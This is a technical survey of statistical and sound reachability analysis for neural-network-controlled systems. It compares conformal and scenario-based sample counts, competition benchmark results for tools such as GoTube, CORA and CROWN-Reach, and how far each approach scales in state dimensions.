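A holdout test can reject a set but does not say how to repair it. Conformal prediction uses the fresh trajectories to set the size of the tube as well. Hashemi and colleagues combine it with a learned model:

1. Simulate a training set and train a neural network, called the surrogate, to predict a whole trajectory from its initial state.
2. Enclose the surrogate's predictions for all initial states, using a sound method for neural networks.
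3. Simulate M fresh calibration trajectories and give each a score for how badly the surrogate predicted it.
4. Choose a threshold q from the sorted scores and widen the enclosure accordingly.

The surrogate predicts all time steps at once, so step 2 sends the initial set through a network only once, and errors cannot compound through a feedback loop. But the network needs an output for every state variable at every time step, or 600 outputs for the quadrotor's twelve variables and 50 time steps.

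The score is the largest weighted error anywhere on the trajectory:

R = max over j of αⱼ · |sⱼ − Fⱼ(s₀)|,

where j runs over all state variables and time steps, s is the simulated trajectory, F the prediction, and α a set of positive weights. If the score is at most q, the error in component j is at most q/αⱼ. Widening the surrogate's enclosure by q/αⱼ in each component therefore captures every trajectory whose score does not exceed q.

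Hashemi and colleagues set q to the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest calibration score. A new score is equally likely to have any rank among all M + 1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − ε.

Calibrating a single score takes far fewer simulations than calibrating each component separately and adding up the error allowances, as an earlier method did. For the quadrotor with ε = 0.01, the earlier method would give each of the 600 components an allowance of 0.01/600 and would need at least 59,999 calibration trajectories for a threshold to exist, whereas the maximum score needs only 99.

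The guarantee from those 99 is an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. For a particular set, the threshold is the largest of the 99 scores, so the tube's coverage falls below 99% with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar figure of 43.6% for 100 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%. They argue that a user who computes a reachable set once needs a guarantee for that reachable set, and they choose a higher threshold to provide it.

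If the threshold is the largest of M scores, the confidence in a coverage of 1 − ε is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^M, the same as for a holdout test without failures. Coverage can fall short only if all M scores fall outside the worst ε fraction of the distribution. A 99% tube with β = 10⁻⁶ therefore needs 1,375 calibration trajectories, regardless of the number of state variables or the horizon.

Scenario optimisation gives the same tube if the user fixes the shape in advance and adjusts only its size. The smallest size that contains all the samples is then the largest score. With m = 1, the simple bound quoted above requires 2,964 trajectories, although 1,375 are enough.

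These counts hold only for the distribution that supplied the calibration data, and Hashemi and colleagues' extension to nearby distributions needs more trajectories. One measure of the distance between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the total variation distance is τ, the method must raise its quantile level by τ. For ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, the minimum for the average guarantee rises from 99 trajectories to about 200. If τ is equal to or greater than ε, no number of trajectories is enough.

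Huang and colleagues try to make the score less sensitive to changes in the distribution. Their model predicts the trajectory from the initial state and the applied inputs, so prediction error comes only from noise and errors in the model. They then calibrate this error and add it to a set computed from all permitted initial states and inputs. In experiments with a five-dimensional linear system and a two-dimensional nonlinear one, average coverage stayed above 99% after they changed the initial states and the controller, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. However, allowing every permitted input probably makes the sets larger, because a particular controller uses only some of those inputs.

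### How the counts compare

The table uses β = 10⁻⁶ throughout. The coverage methods use ε = 0.01, and the last column repeats the covering example with L = 1 and a margin of 0.2.

| Dimensions | Holdout test or largest score | Scenario box | Scenario ellipsoid | Covering every initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,375 | 3,564 | 3,764 | 2,280 |
| 6 | 1,375 | 5,164 | 8,164 | 3.6 × 10⁸ |
| 12 | 1,375 | 7,564 | 20,764 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

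The 1,375 figure excludes the simulations used to fit the set or train the surrogate. Larger plants also take longer to simulate, so the running time may increase with dimension even though the number of simulations does not.

Lew and colleagues' example uses almost the same number of simulations, 1,376, to support a claim about every trajectory of a two-dimensional loop with a known Lipschitz constant. The 1,375 simulations here support a claim about 99% of the trajectories, under the distribution that the user chose, but the claim applies to any loop.

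### Rare regions, loose sets and persistent disturbances

A tube with 99% coverage can miss an unsafe region whose probability is as high as 1%, and in high dimensions such a region can be wide in every variable. If the initial set is a box with a uniform distribution, the corner where every variable is in the top tenth of its range has a probability of 1% in two dimensions, one in a million in six, and one in a trillion in twelve. A sample of 1,375 initial states almost certainly includes a point from that corner in two dimensions, but the chance is 0.14% in six dimensions and about one in 730 million in twelve.

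The old pendulum benchmark shows that the worst starts can lie in such a corner. To rule out a failure there, the user would have to reduce ε below the corner's probability. This takes about 14 million trajectories in six dimensions and 14 trillion in twelve, so the number needed again grows exponentially with dimension. Deliberately sampling the corners helps if the user knows where to look, but the coverage figure then applies to the new distribution.

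The fixed simulation count also doesn't guarantee a tight set. Huang and colleagues point out that the entire state space satisfies the coverage condition too. A holdout test will accept a box too large to be useful, and the accuracy of the trajectory model limits how tight a conformal tube can be. If the model mispredicts the pendulum's angle by 0.3 rad at one time step in a few calibration runs, the largest score can force a margin of 0.3 rad at that step for every trajectory.

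Poor weights can also make the tube too loose, because all components share one threshold. If one variable typically has an error of 0.01 and another an error of 1, equal weights give both a margin of about 1. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train the weights together with the surrogate. They also train the surrogate to reduce a high quantile of the errors instead of the mean squared error, since the threshold depends on the worst predictions.

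Disturbances that can change at every step also add uncertain dimensions. Lew and Pavone draw a separate disturbance for each step, so one disturbance variable adds 20 dimensions over the pendulum's 20 steps. If a method has to account for every combination of disturbances, the number of trajectories it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A coverage method still needs only 1,375 trajectories, but its result depends heavily on how the simulator draws the disturbances.

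If a state starts at 0 and moves by between −1 and 1 in each of 20 steps, its reachable set at the end is [−20, 20]. When the simulator draws each movement independently and uniformly, the movements mostly cancel out. 99% of runs end within about 6.6 of the start, and the farthest of 1,375 runs typically ends a little less than 9 away. A steady wind that moves the state by 1 in the same direction at every step takes it to 20. A sound tool has to include that trajectory, even though it ends far outside a statistical tube that meets its coverage guarantee.

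## Verdicts and running times on the shared competition benchmarks

The competition has included a statistical tool only in 2024, when GoTube v2.0 ran on the same server and the same 12 benchmarks as CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV. The organisers have since kept the benchmarks and the server, so the sound tools' times from 2025 and 2026 can be compared with GoTube's from 2024.

### The twelve benchmarks

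The third column of the table counts the state variables that start anywhere in a range instead of at a fixed value.

| Benchmark | State variables | Uncertain at start | Control period | Horizon | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 4 | 0.1 s | 5 s | keep a safe distance from a braking car |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 4 | 1 s | 20 s | keep every variable within ±2 |
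| TORA, tanh and sigmoid controllers | 4 | 4 | 0.5 s | 5 s | reach a goal region |
| Unicycle | 4 | 4 | 0.2 s | 10 s | reach a goal region |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 1 | 1 s | 10 s | stay more than 100 ft above or below another aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | 0.05 s | 1 s | keep the angle in [0, 1] from 0.5 s on |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 4 | 0.05 s | 1 s | keep every variable in [−1.7, 2] |
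| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 | 4 | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | keep every variable within ±1.5 |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 0.1 s | 2 s | keep the sideways position and three angles within ±1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 0.1 s | 3 s | avoid an unsafe region |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 0.1 s | 5 s | reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 1 s | 40 s | keep the speed below a limit that rises with distance from the target |
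| Navigation | 4 | 2 | 0.2 s | 6 s | avoid an obstacle and be in the goal region at 6 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 0.02 s | 10 s | keep position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 s on |

TORA has three controllers, and the double pendulum and the navigation task have two each. VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. It adds eight instances, because the tools analyse four initial climb rates, each under two assumptions about the pilot's response. These bring the total to 23 instances.

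The VerticalCAS specification covers every acceleration that the pilot may choose at each step. In the 2024 to 2026 editions, the tools instead analyzed a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration or one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The second pilot causes a violation at three of the four climb rates, which also refutes the original specification at those rates. At the remaining rate, −19.5, the system is safe with either pilot, but these results don't cover a pilot who varies the acceleration between steps.

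### The 2024 verdicts

In the competition's first edition, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) reported on three sound tools, NNV, Sherlock and Verisig, which on average verified fewer than two of the five benchmarks. By 2024, every participating tool reached a verdict on most of the instances it tried. In the tables of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, GoTube reached a verdict on 22 of the 23 instances with the full initial set, CROWN-Reach on 21, CORA on 19, and JuliaReach and NNV on 15 each. JuliaReach's total is low partly because its developers analysed VerticalCAS only with the middle acceleration.

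GoTube v2.0 extends the original tool, which computed tubes but did not check specifications and could handle only one controller. It can be run quickly at low confidence first. If the result is "falsified" or "unknown", there is no need to continue, because more samples would not turn it into "verified". If the result is "verified", the confidence is raised to the required level, which was 90% in the competition.

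GoTube agreed with the sound tools on every instance where both reached a verdict. It verified 15 instances, and CROWN-Reach proved 14 of them in the same year, all except CartPole. Sound tools also falsified all seven instances that GoTube falsified.

Two of GoTube's falsifications have a weaker basis than the sound tools' results, because either violation could have come from overestimation alone. According to the results table, the verdict for the double pendulum with the more robust controller comes from the tube. For the airplane, GoTube stopped at the first time step because the computed set already violated the specification. The airplane's three angles start anywhere in [0, 1] and must not exceed 1, so even a slight overestimate at the start crosses the limit, whether or not the controller is safe. Both verdicts are still correct, because CORA and JuliaReach enclosed actual violating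 trajectories.

On these two instances, every tool that achieved falsification took between 1 and 11 seconds. GoTube had no clear advantage, since a sound tool also needs only one bad trajectory to falsify.

### The 2024 running times

The times differ far more on the instances the tools verified. Each number below is the time in seconds a tool took to verify an instance from its full initial set.

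| Instance | GoTube | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 7.9 | 214.9 | 3,465 | smaller set only | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 5.7 | unknown | 68.5 | 1,520 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 5.0 | unknown | 130.1 | unknown | unknown |
| Navigation, robust controller | 5.0 | 13.9 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 1,903 |
| Unicycle | 3.5 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 36.7 | unknown |
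| Single pendulum | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 471 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 5.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 184.3 | 19.6 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 2.6 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 282 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 1.4 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 411 |
| Attitude control | 10.8 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | unknown |
| Adaptive cruise control | 90.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 25.0 |
| CartPole | 39.9 | smaller set only | unknown | no result | unknown |
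| Spacecraft docking | smaller set only | unknown | no result | smaller set only | unknown |

GoTube's speed advantage was largest on instances where sound tools had to split the initial set into pieces. On the quadrotor, it was 439 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, which analysed 1,024 pieces, and 27 times as fast as CORA. On the double pendulum, it was 12 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, which used 225 pieces, and 269 times as fast as JuliaReach, which used 72. For the standard navigation controller, CROWN-Reach was the only sound tool to succeed that year. It needed 640 pieces and took 26 times as long as GoTube.

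However, the sound tools were generally faster than GoTube where one pass over the whole initial set was enough. All four were faster on adaptive cruise control, where JuliaReach was 113 times as fast as GoTube. On attitude control, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach took 3 to 7 seconds, and GoTube took 11. JuliaReach also didn't need to split the initial set for TORA with the tanh controller, where it was about ten times as fast as GoTube.

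Two results do not fit this pattern. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 12 pieces for TORA with the ReLU controller and still finished in about half GoTube's time. On the unicycle, GoTube was faster than CORA and CROWN-Reach, although neither tool's developers report any splits for that benchmark.

JuliaReach's results show how much of the difference comes from splitting, because its developers report the number of pieces. They say they analysed TORA's pieces one after another. Assuming they did the same for the other split benchmarks, the total time divided by the number of pieces is the average time per piece.

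| Instance | Pieces | Time per piece | GoTube's whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 240 | 0.8 s | 5.0 s |
| Single pendulum | 12 | 1.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Unicycle | 21 | 1.7 s | 3.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 72 | 21.1 s | 5.7 s |

On three of these four instances, JuliaReach analyses a piece in less time than GoTube needs for its whole run, and is slower overall only because it has so many pieces to analyse. The server has 64 processor cores, so JuliaReach could in principle analyse many pieces at once. If every piece took the average time and the cores did not slow each other down, TORA would take four rounds, or about 3 seconds, and JuliaReach would be faster than GoTube on the first three instances. The double pendulum would still take two rounds, or about 42 seconds, which is more than seven times as long as GoTube takes.

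The sound tools' times also vary more than GoTube's. JuliaReach's times for verified instances range from about a millisecond for one VerticalCAS case to 25 minutes for the double pendulum. All but three of GoTube's runs took between 1 and 11 seconds. GoTube took 2 to 4 seconds even on the VerticalCAS cases, whereas CORA and CROWN-Reach took less than 0.3 seconds on each. Much of GoTube's time on small problems is therefore probably fixed startup time.

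The three slower runs were adaptive cruise control at 90 seconds, docking from a reduced initial set at 54, and CartPole at 40. For docking, GoTube took only 4.1 seconds to build a tube for the full initial set when its developers allowed a looser tube and did not check the safety property. The smaller set, with the safety property checked, took 13 times as long. The slower runs may have taken longer because GoTube needs more samples when the tube is tighter.

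The other two slow benchmarks probably need tight tubes as well. In adaptive cruise control, as in docking, the limit depends on the state, because the safe distance is 10 + 1.4 times the car's speed. An enclosure that does not capture how distance and speed are related has to allow for the worst combination of the two. CartPole requires three variables to stay within a thousandth of their targets. The organisers do not explain these times, so this is an inference from how GoTube works.

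### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The organisers have run all tools on shared hardware since the 2023 edition, described in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). The suite had ten benchmarks that year, and the organisers added navigation and CartPole in 2024. They have not changed the suite since, and Sasaki and colleagues compare the 2025 and 2026 times directly. The table shows some of the larger changes in running time and includes CROWN-Reach's quadrotor time as an example of a stable result.

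| Instance | Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CORA | 214.9 s | 30.4 s | 33.4 s |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 3,465 s | 3,485 s | 3,466 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | CORA | unknown | 423.5 s | 411.6 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | CORA | 13.9 s | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | NNV | 1,903 s | 405 s | did not take part |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | JuliaReach | 1,520 s | 2,399 s | 825 s |
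| TORA, ReLU controller | JuliaReach | 184 s | 232 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | JuliaReach | 36.7 s | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 14.0 s | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Single pendulum | NNV | 471 s | 99.5 s | did not take part |

CORA's running time on the quadrotor benchmark fell in 2025 to about a seventh of its 2024 value. In the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, CORA's developers say they tuned the parameters for every benchmark to balance precision against computing time, which probably accounts for much of the gain. CORA also verified the standard navigation controller for the first time that year.

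JuliaReach's times for the double pendulum and for TORA with the ReLU controller rose in 2025 and fell in 2026, while its unicycle and single pendulum times fell in both years. Sasaki and colleagues report that changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, and that the developers then rewrote their Taylor model libraries. The double pendulum took almost three times as long in 2025 as in 2026, although both runs used the same 72 pieces and the same settings. A twofold or threefold difference between two tools may therefore come from the software rather than the method.

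On the hardest instances, GoTube's 2024 times are still shorter than the best 2026 times from sound tools, though on the quadrotor GoTube is now only about 4 times as fast, down from 27. It is still 12 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, the fastest sound tool, on the double pendulum and 27 times as fast on the standard navigation controller. On adaptive cruise control, JuliaReach is now 184 times as fast as GoTube, up from 113. CORA is now faster than GoTube on the robust navigation controller, taking 2.3 seconds compared with 5.0.

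immrax joined in 2025 with some of the shortest times in the competition. In 2026 it verified adaptive cruise control in 0.12 seconds and TORA with the tanh and sigmoid controllers in 0.04 seconds each. These times are for a different problem, because immrax updates the control input continuously. The results for attitude control are also unclear. The 2026 table lists the benchmark as falsified by immrax, but the accompanying text says that its developers were able to verify it.

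Between 2024 and 2026, the number of instances that at least one sound tool had verified from the full initial set did not grow. CORA's one new success was the standard navigation controller, which CROWN-Reach had already verified. The 2026 totals, out of 23 instances, were 21 for CROWN-Reach, 20 for CORA and 15 for JuliaReach.

No sampling or conformal tool took part in 2025 or 2026, so GoTube's results are still the only statistical ones from the competition. The competition reports cover only the tools that entered, so someone may have run a statistical tool on these benchmarks elsewhere.

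### CartPole and docking

By 2026, no sound tool in the competition had verified CartPole or spacecraft docking from the full initial set. GoTube had verified only CartPole.

In CartPole, the cart starts within 0.1 of the middle of its rail and the pole within 0.1 rad of upright, with both velocities between −0.05 and 0.05. GoTube verified this whole set of initial states in 40 seconds. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after about 6 seconds in all three years. NNV also left the benchmark undecided, and the JuliaReach and immrax teams report no result for it.

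CORA verified CartPole only from reduced initial sets. In 2025 and 2026, its developers cut each range to 40% of its width around the same centre. This leaves

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256,

or about 2.6% of the original volume. CORA took 227 seconds for this set in 2026. In 2024 it had taken only 26 seconds, but the axes of the published plot suggest that the initial set was much smaller that year.

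Covering the full set would take three pieces of the 40% size in each dimension, or 81 in total. At 227 seconds each, analysing them one after another would take about five hours, which is long but feasible. It could take longer, because the outer pieces start with the pole further from upright and may need finer splitting than the central one. CORA's developers do not report such an attempt, so no sound method has confirmed GoTube's result for the other 97% of the initial set.

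GoTube does worse on docking. It built a tube for the full initial set but did not verify the speed limit. Its results table has a check mark for that set in a row labelled "trajectories only". GoTube verified the limit only after its developers halved the radius of the initial set. JuliaReach's developers halved only the two velocity ranges and kept the full range of positions.

If GoTube's developers halved all four ranges around their centres, GoTube covered a sixteenth of the original volume and JuliaReach covered a quarter. JuliaReach's set would then contain all of GoTube's. JuliaReach was also faster on this benchmark, finishing in 4.0 seconds in 2024 compared with GoTube's 54.2. Because JuliaReach is sound, its result is a proof, which is a stronger guarantee than GoTube's statistical one.

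Halving the velocities also makes the problem much easier. At the fastest and closest start in the full set, the craft's speed is 0.396, only 0.007 below the limit. Halving the velocity in each direction at the same position lowers the speed to 0.198 and widens the margin to 0.205. The reduced sets leave out the starts where the controller has almost no room for error, so both results are weak evidence about the original problem.

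Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on docking to its safety specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. This does not fully explain CORA's result, because CORA's computed set grows out of control and would probably exceed a simple speed limit too.

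## How many state dimensions each approach has reached

Papers on reachability usually give the size of a system as the number of state variables in the plant. Three other numbers also affect how hard the system is to analyse:

- the initially uncertain states, which determine how quickly splitting becomes too expensive,
- the controller inputs, which are the numbers that the network reads,
- the control periods before the horizon, which determine how often a tool has to push a set through the network and the plant.

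Five competition benchmarks show that a system can be large in one of these respects and small in another. The last column indicates whether any sound tool had proved the specification for the full initial set by 2026.

| Benchmark | Plant states | Uncertain at start | Controller inputs | Control periods | Sound proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 12 | 50 | yes |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 4 | 5 | 50 | yes |
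| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 | yes |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | no |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 5 | 500 | no |

The CartPole network takes the sine and cosine of the pole's angle instead of the angle, so it has five inputs for four states. The cruise controller also has five inputs, but two, the set speed and the time gap, are constant. A camera-based controller can have thousands of inputs even if the plant has only a few states.

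Docking and CartPole, the two benchmarks without a proof, have the fewest state dimensions. Docking has an unusually thin safety margin, while CartPole's difficulty comes more from its dynamics and long horizon.

### Why CartPole is harder than the quadrotor

CartPole's pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving to balance it. With the constants that Sasaki and colleagues list, a small uncontrolled deviation from upright grows at about 5.4 per second, or 11% per control period, so it doubles every six or seven periods. The benchmark runs for 500 periods. In the real loop, the controller more than cancels this growth, but the computed reachable set includes that effect only to the extent that the tool preserves the link between state and control. Any deviation that the tool treats as independent of the control keeps growing by 11% per period.

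Without control, a small deviation of the quadrotor near hover grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth. A deviation of the single pendulum does grow exponentially, but its growth rate is at most 1.4 per second and the benchmark lasts one second, so it grows by a factor of at most about 4.

CartPole's specification is also stricter. The pole starts within 0.1 rad of upright and must stay within 0.001 rad from 8 s onward, so the enclosure has to shrink to a hundredth of its initial width. The quadrotor's altitude range only has to shrink from 0.8 to 0.12, about a seventh of its initial width.

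This explanation is an inference from the equations, since the organisers mention only the high control frequency. A high frequency may do little harm by itself, because an error in the control input acts for less time when the period is short. But a tool may also lose precision in every period, however short, for example when it merges generators.

GoTube avoids this loss of precision, because every simulated trajectory includes the controller's actual correction in each of the 500 periods.

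### The largest statistical experiments

In their 2024 paper on distribution shift, Hashemi and colleagues analysed a quadcopter with 12 states and a neural controller. The plant has the same equations and constants as the competition's quadrotor. Its six uncertain states start within ±0.2 instead of the competition's ±0.4, so the initial set has 1/64 of the volume. The simulator also adds Gaussian noise to all 12 state equations at each of 100 time steps, so a trajectory depends on 1,206 random numbers, six for its start and 1,200 for the noise.

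They simulated 40,000 trajectories to train the surrogate, 2,000 to adjust the error weights and 20,000 to calibrate the tube. Predicting every state at every time step would require 1,200 outputs, which they considered impractical to train, so they trained the surrogate on every second time step and interpolated the rest. Training took 124 minutes, and computing the tube took less than three minutes. The target coverage was 99.99%, and all 10,000 trajectories in a separate test stayed inside the tube.

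The calibration count does not depend on dimension, but the method also requires NNV to enclose the surrogate's predictions for the whole initial set, and that step does. NNV used 64 star sets for it. Since 64 is 2⁶, each of the six uncertain ranges was probably cut in half. If all 12 states were uncertain, halving every range would produce 4,096 pieces. The method thus avoids splitting the initial set for the control loop but may still need to split it for the surrogate.

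Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, replace the single large surrogate with many small ones. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the trajectory into segments, which can be as short as one time step.
2. For each segment, train a small network that predicts it directly from the initial state.
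3. Compute the mean and covariance of the prediction errors in each segment, and use the eigenvectors of the covariance as new axes.
4. Measure the errors from their mean along these axes, and divide each by the largest value seen in training. The largest ratio anywhere on the trajectory is its score.
5. Calibrate the score on fresh trajectories and widen the predictions accordingly.

The networks for the quadcopter have only 24 hidden neurons each, which is small enough for NNV to compute their outputs exactly.

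The new axes reduce the margin when errors occur together. Suppose the errors in two variables lie within 0.1 of the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). An upright box around them has an area of about 4.6, while a box aligned with the diagonal has an area of about 0.57.

Smaller networks also allow longer horizons. In one experiment, a quadcopter flies to a sequence of goals while the simulator records its state 1,000 times per second for five seconds. The tube covers steps 500 to 5,000, leaving out the first half second. Hashemi and colleagues trained a network for every tenth step and interpolated the networks in between. The controller comes from a paper on training neural controllers, so it is probably a neural network too.

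Their largest plant is a powertrain with 27 states and three operating modes, simulated for 4,000 steps. They do not mention a neural controller for it. The initial set is too large for the exact computation, so they use NNV's approximate computation.

The 99.99% coverage figure for the quadcopter is an average over possible calibration sets. The formula in PCA-DDReach sets the threshold for 99.99% at the largest of the 20,000 calibration scores. With a single calibration set, the true coverage has about a 14% chance of being below 99.99%, but only about a 0.25% chance of being below 99.97%.

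### Nine uncertain states and a learned policy

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, study a different kind of set, the backward reachable tube. It contains all initial states from which the system will reach a given target, such as a collision, whatever the controller does. States outside the tube are safe if the controller acts well enough. Computing the tube exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state dimensions, so Lin and Bansal use DeepReach, a toolbox that trains a neural network to approximate the solution. The network estimates how close the system will come to a collision under the best possible control. The gradient of this estimate determines the steering, so the network is part of the control loop but does not output the commands directly.

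The largest system tested with the statistical approach consists of three cars, each with two position coordinates and a heading. All nine states are uncertain at the start, compared with six for the quadrotor. The statistical approach tests a candidate safe set by drawing initial states from it, simulating each one under the learned policy and counting the collisions.

In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations ended in a collision. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the candidate set is therefore safe. If there had been no collisions, that many simulations would have been just enough to claim 99.999% safety with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

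When Lin and Bansal lowered the safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, which allows more collisions, the safe volume they could certify rose from 0.56 to 0.81. The certified volume also depends on the quality of the learned solution. For a six-state rocket that must land while avoiding no-go zones, they could not certify any safe volume at 99.99% with the original network, but they certified a volume of 0.19 after retraining it on simulated outcomes.

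These results concern the share of initial states that are safe under one policy. They do not give a tube around the trajectories, so they are not directly comparable with the quadcopter results.

Huang and colleagues tested their conformal method on much smaller systems, with five and two states and no neural controller. Most of their runs cover five time steps, and the entire computation for 50 steps took 0.05 s. Nothing in the method rules out larger systems, but the experiments do not show how well it would work on them.

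The trajectory counts in the table include training and calibration but not later tests. The times for PCA-DDReach are totals across all networks. The actual elapsed time was shorter because 18 processes trained the networks in parallel.

| System | States | Time steps | Trajectories | Coverage or safety level | Computing time | Neural controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter, 2024 method | 12 | 100 | 62,000 | 99.99% | 127 min | yes |
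| Hovering quadcopter, PCA-DDReach | 12 | 100 | 62,000 | 99.99% | 68 min | yes |
| Quadcopter visiting goals, PCA-DDReach | 12 | 4,501 | 40,000 | 99.99% | 4.3 h | probably |
| Powertrain, PCA-DDReach | 27 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 95%, allowing a 4% distribution shift | 4.6 h | none mentioned |
| Linear plant, Huang and colleagues | 5 | 5, or 50 in one test | 200 | 95% with 95% confidence | 0.05 s for 50 steps | no |
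| Three cars, Lin and Bansal | 9 | not stated | 3,684,118 | 99.979% with 90% confidence | not stated | policy from a learned value function |

### A sound analysis with 200 states

A sound method has handled the most state variables in a loop with a neural controller. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) computes enclosures for a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, more than seven times as many as the powertrain has. It encloses the states in a box, using the interval method behind immrax.

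A box in 200 dimensions takes only 400 numbers to store, compared with 40,200 for a zonotope with 200 generators. A polynomial of order 3 in 200 variables has about 1.4 million coefficients for each state variable. Jafarpour and colleagues note that methods that combine function approximations of the plant and the network, such as JuliaReach's, generally do not scale well to large systems.

A box takes little computation to represent but can lose the link between state and control, so the paper compares two ways of computing the box's motion. The simpler one inserts the network's output bounds into the bounds for the plant. The other first combines linear bounds on the network with bounds on the plant's derivatives, so that opposing effects can cancel.

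An invented plant shows the difference. Let

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + u, with u = −x₂,

and let both states range over [−1, 1]. On the upper face of the box, where x₁ = 1, the simpler method allows x₂ = 1 together with u = 1. Its bound on the speed is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the face moves outwards. The other method cancels x₂ against u first and obtains −1, so the face moves inwards, as it should.

Whether a box stays small depends more on how strongly the variables affect each other than on how many there are. If each variable decays at a rate of 1 and all the others together push it with a strength of at most 0.5, the box shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5, whether it has 2 dimensions or 200. Platoons suit this analysis because each vehicle typically responds to only a few neighbours, so the total influence on it need not increase as the platoon gets longer.

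A box enclosure can also grow when the system is stable. Consider a vehicle with position p and velocity v that returns to p = 0 with acceleration −p − 2v. If both start within ±1, the true position is within 0.08 of zero after five seconds, but the box allows positions up to 9.6. The box doesn't capture the relation between position and velocity, so it allows a vehicle at the edge of its range to keep moving outwards. A hundred such vehicles driving independently would have 200 states, but the enclosure for each vehicle would be the same, because the overestimate comes from the time horizon and the shape of the set.

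Splitting the domain helps little with 200 states. To show how splitting tightens interval bounds, Jafarpour and colleagues divide the domain of a function of two variables into 1,024 sections, or 32 per variable. The same division in 200 dimensions would produce about 10³⁰¹ sections. An interval analysis of 200 states therefore has to work with few sections, which requires a suitable structure, a short horizon or a specification that tolerates loose bounds. The immrax team, which uses the same approach, reports no result for CartPole, which has four states.

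### Linear plants

Verification can handle far more state dimensions when the plant has linear dynamics and no neural controller. Lin and Bansal cite *Numerical verification of affine systems with up to a billion dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2019) among the specialised methods for such dynamics. Affine means linear apart from constant terms.

Linearity helps because the state at time t is a fixed matrix times the initial state, x(t) = e^(At) x(0). Suppose the specification limits one quantity cᵀx(t), and the initial set is a box with centre m and half-widths rᵢ. With wᵀ = cᵀe^(At), the largest value this quantity can take is exactly

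wᵀm + |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ.

A tool can therefore check the limit at a given time by computing one vector, w, without representing the n-dimensional reachable set, splitting the initial set or enclosing one box in another. A neural controller usually makes the loop nonlinear, and then no single w works for all initial states.

### Where only one approach has results

Sound methods have therefore handled plants with more states than the statistical experiments have. But the statistical experiments include features that the large sound analyses avoid, especially unbounded noise. Huang and colleagues point out that under Gaussian noise, the reachable states fill the whole state space after a single step. This means that no bounded sound enclosure can exist for the noisy quadcopter or powertrain. A sound analysis would have to replace the noise with a bounded disturbance, which changes the problem.

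The powertrain plant and its initial set come from a 2012 paper by Althoff and Krogh on reachability analysis of hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations. Set-based methods have therefore probably handled the version without noise.

Statistical methods face no comparable obstacle on the platoon. A holdout test needs the same number of simulations for 200 states as for two, although it would support only a coverage claim. The table below groups the systems by which approach has published results and shows whether the other approach faces a known obstacle.

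| Handled by | System | States | Why it is in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Quadrotor without noise | 12 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and GoTube verified it |
| Both | Adaptive cruise control | 6 | GoTube and several sound tools verified it |
| Statistical methods only | CartPole, full initial set | 4 | sound tools tried and failed, though CORA verified a smaller set |
| Statistical methods only | Quadcopter with Gaussian noise | 12 | no bounded sound enclosure exists |
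| Statistical methods only | Powertrain with Gaussian noise | 27 | no bounded sound enclosure exists, but sound methods have probably handled the version without noise |
| Statistical methods only | Three cars and rocket landing with learned policies | 9 and 6 | impractical for grid methods; no published attempt with other sound methods is known |
| Sound methods only | Vehicle platoon with neural control | up to 200 | no published statistical attempt is known |
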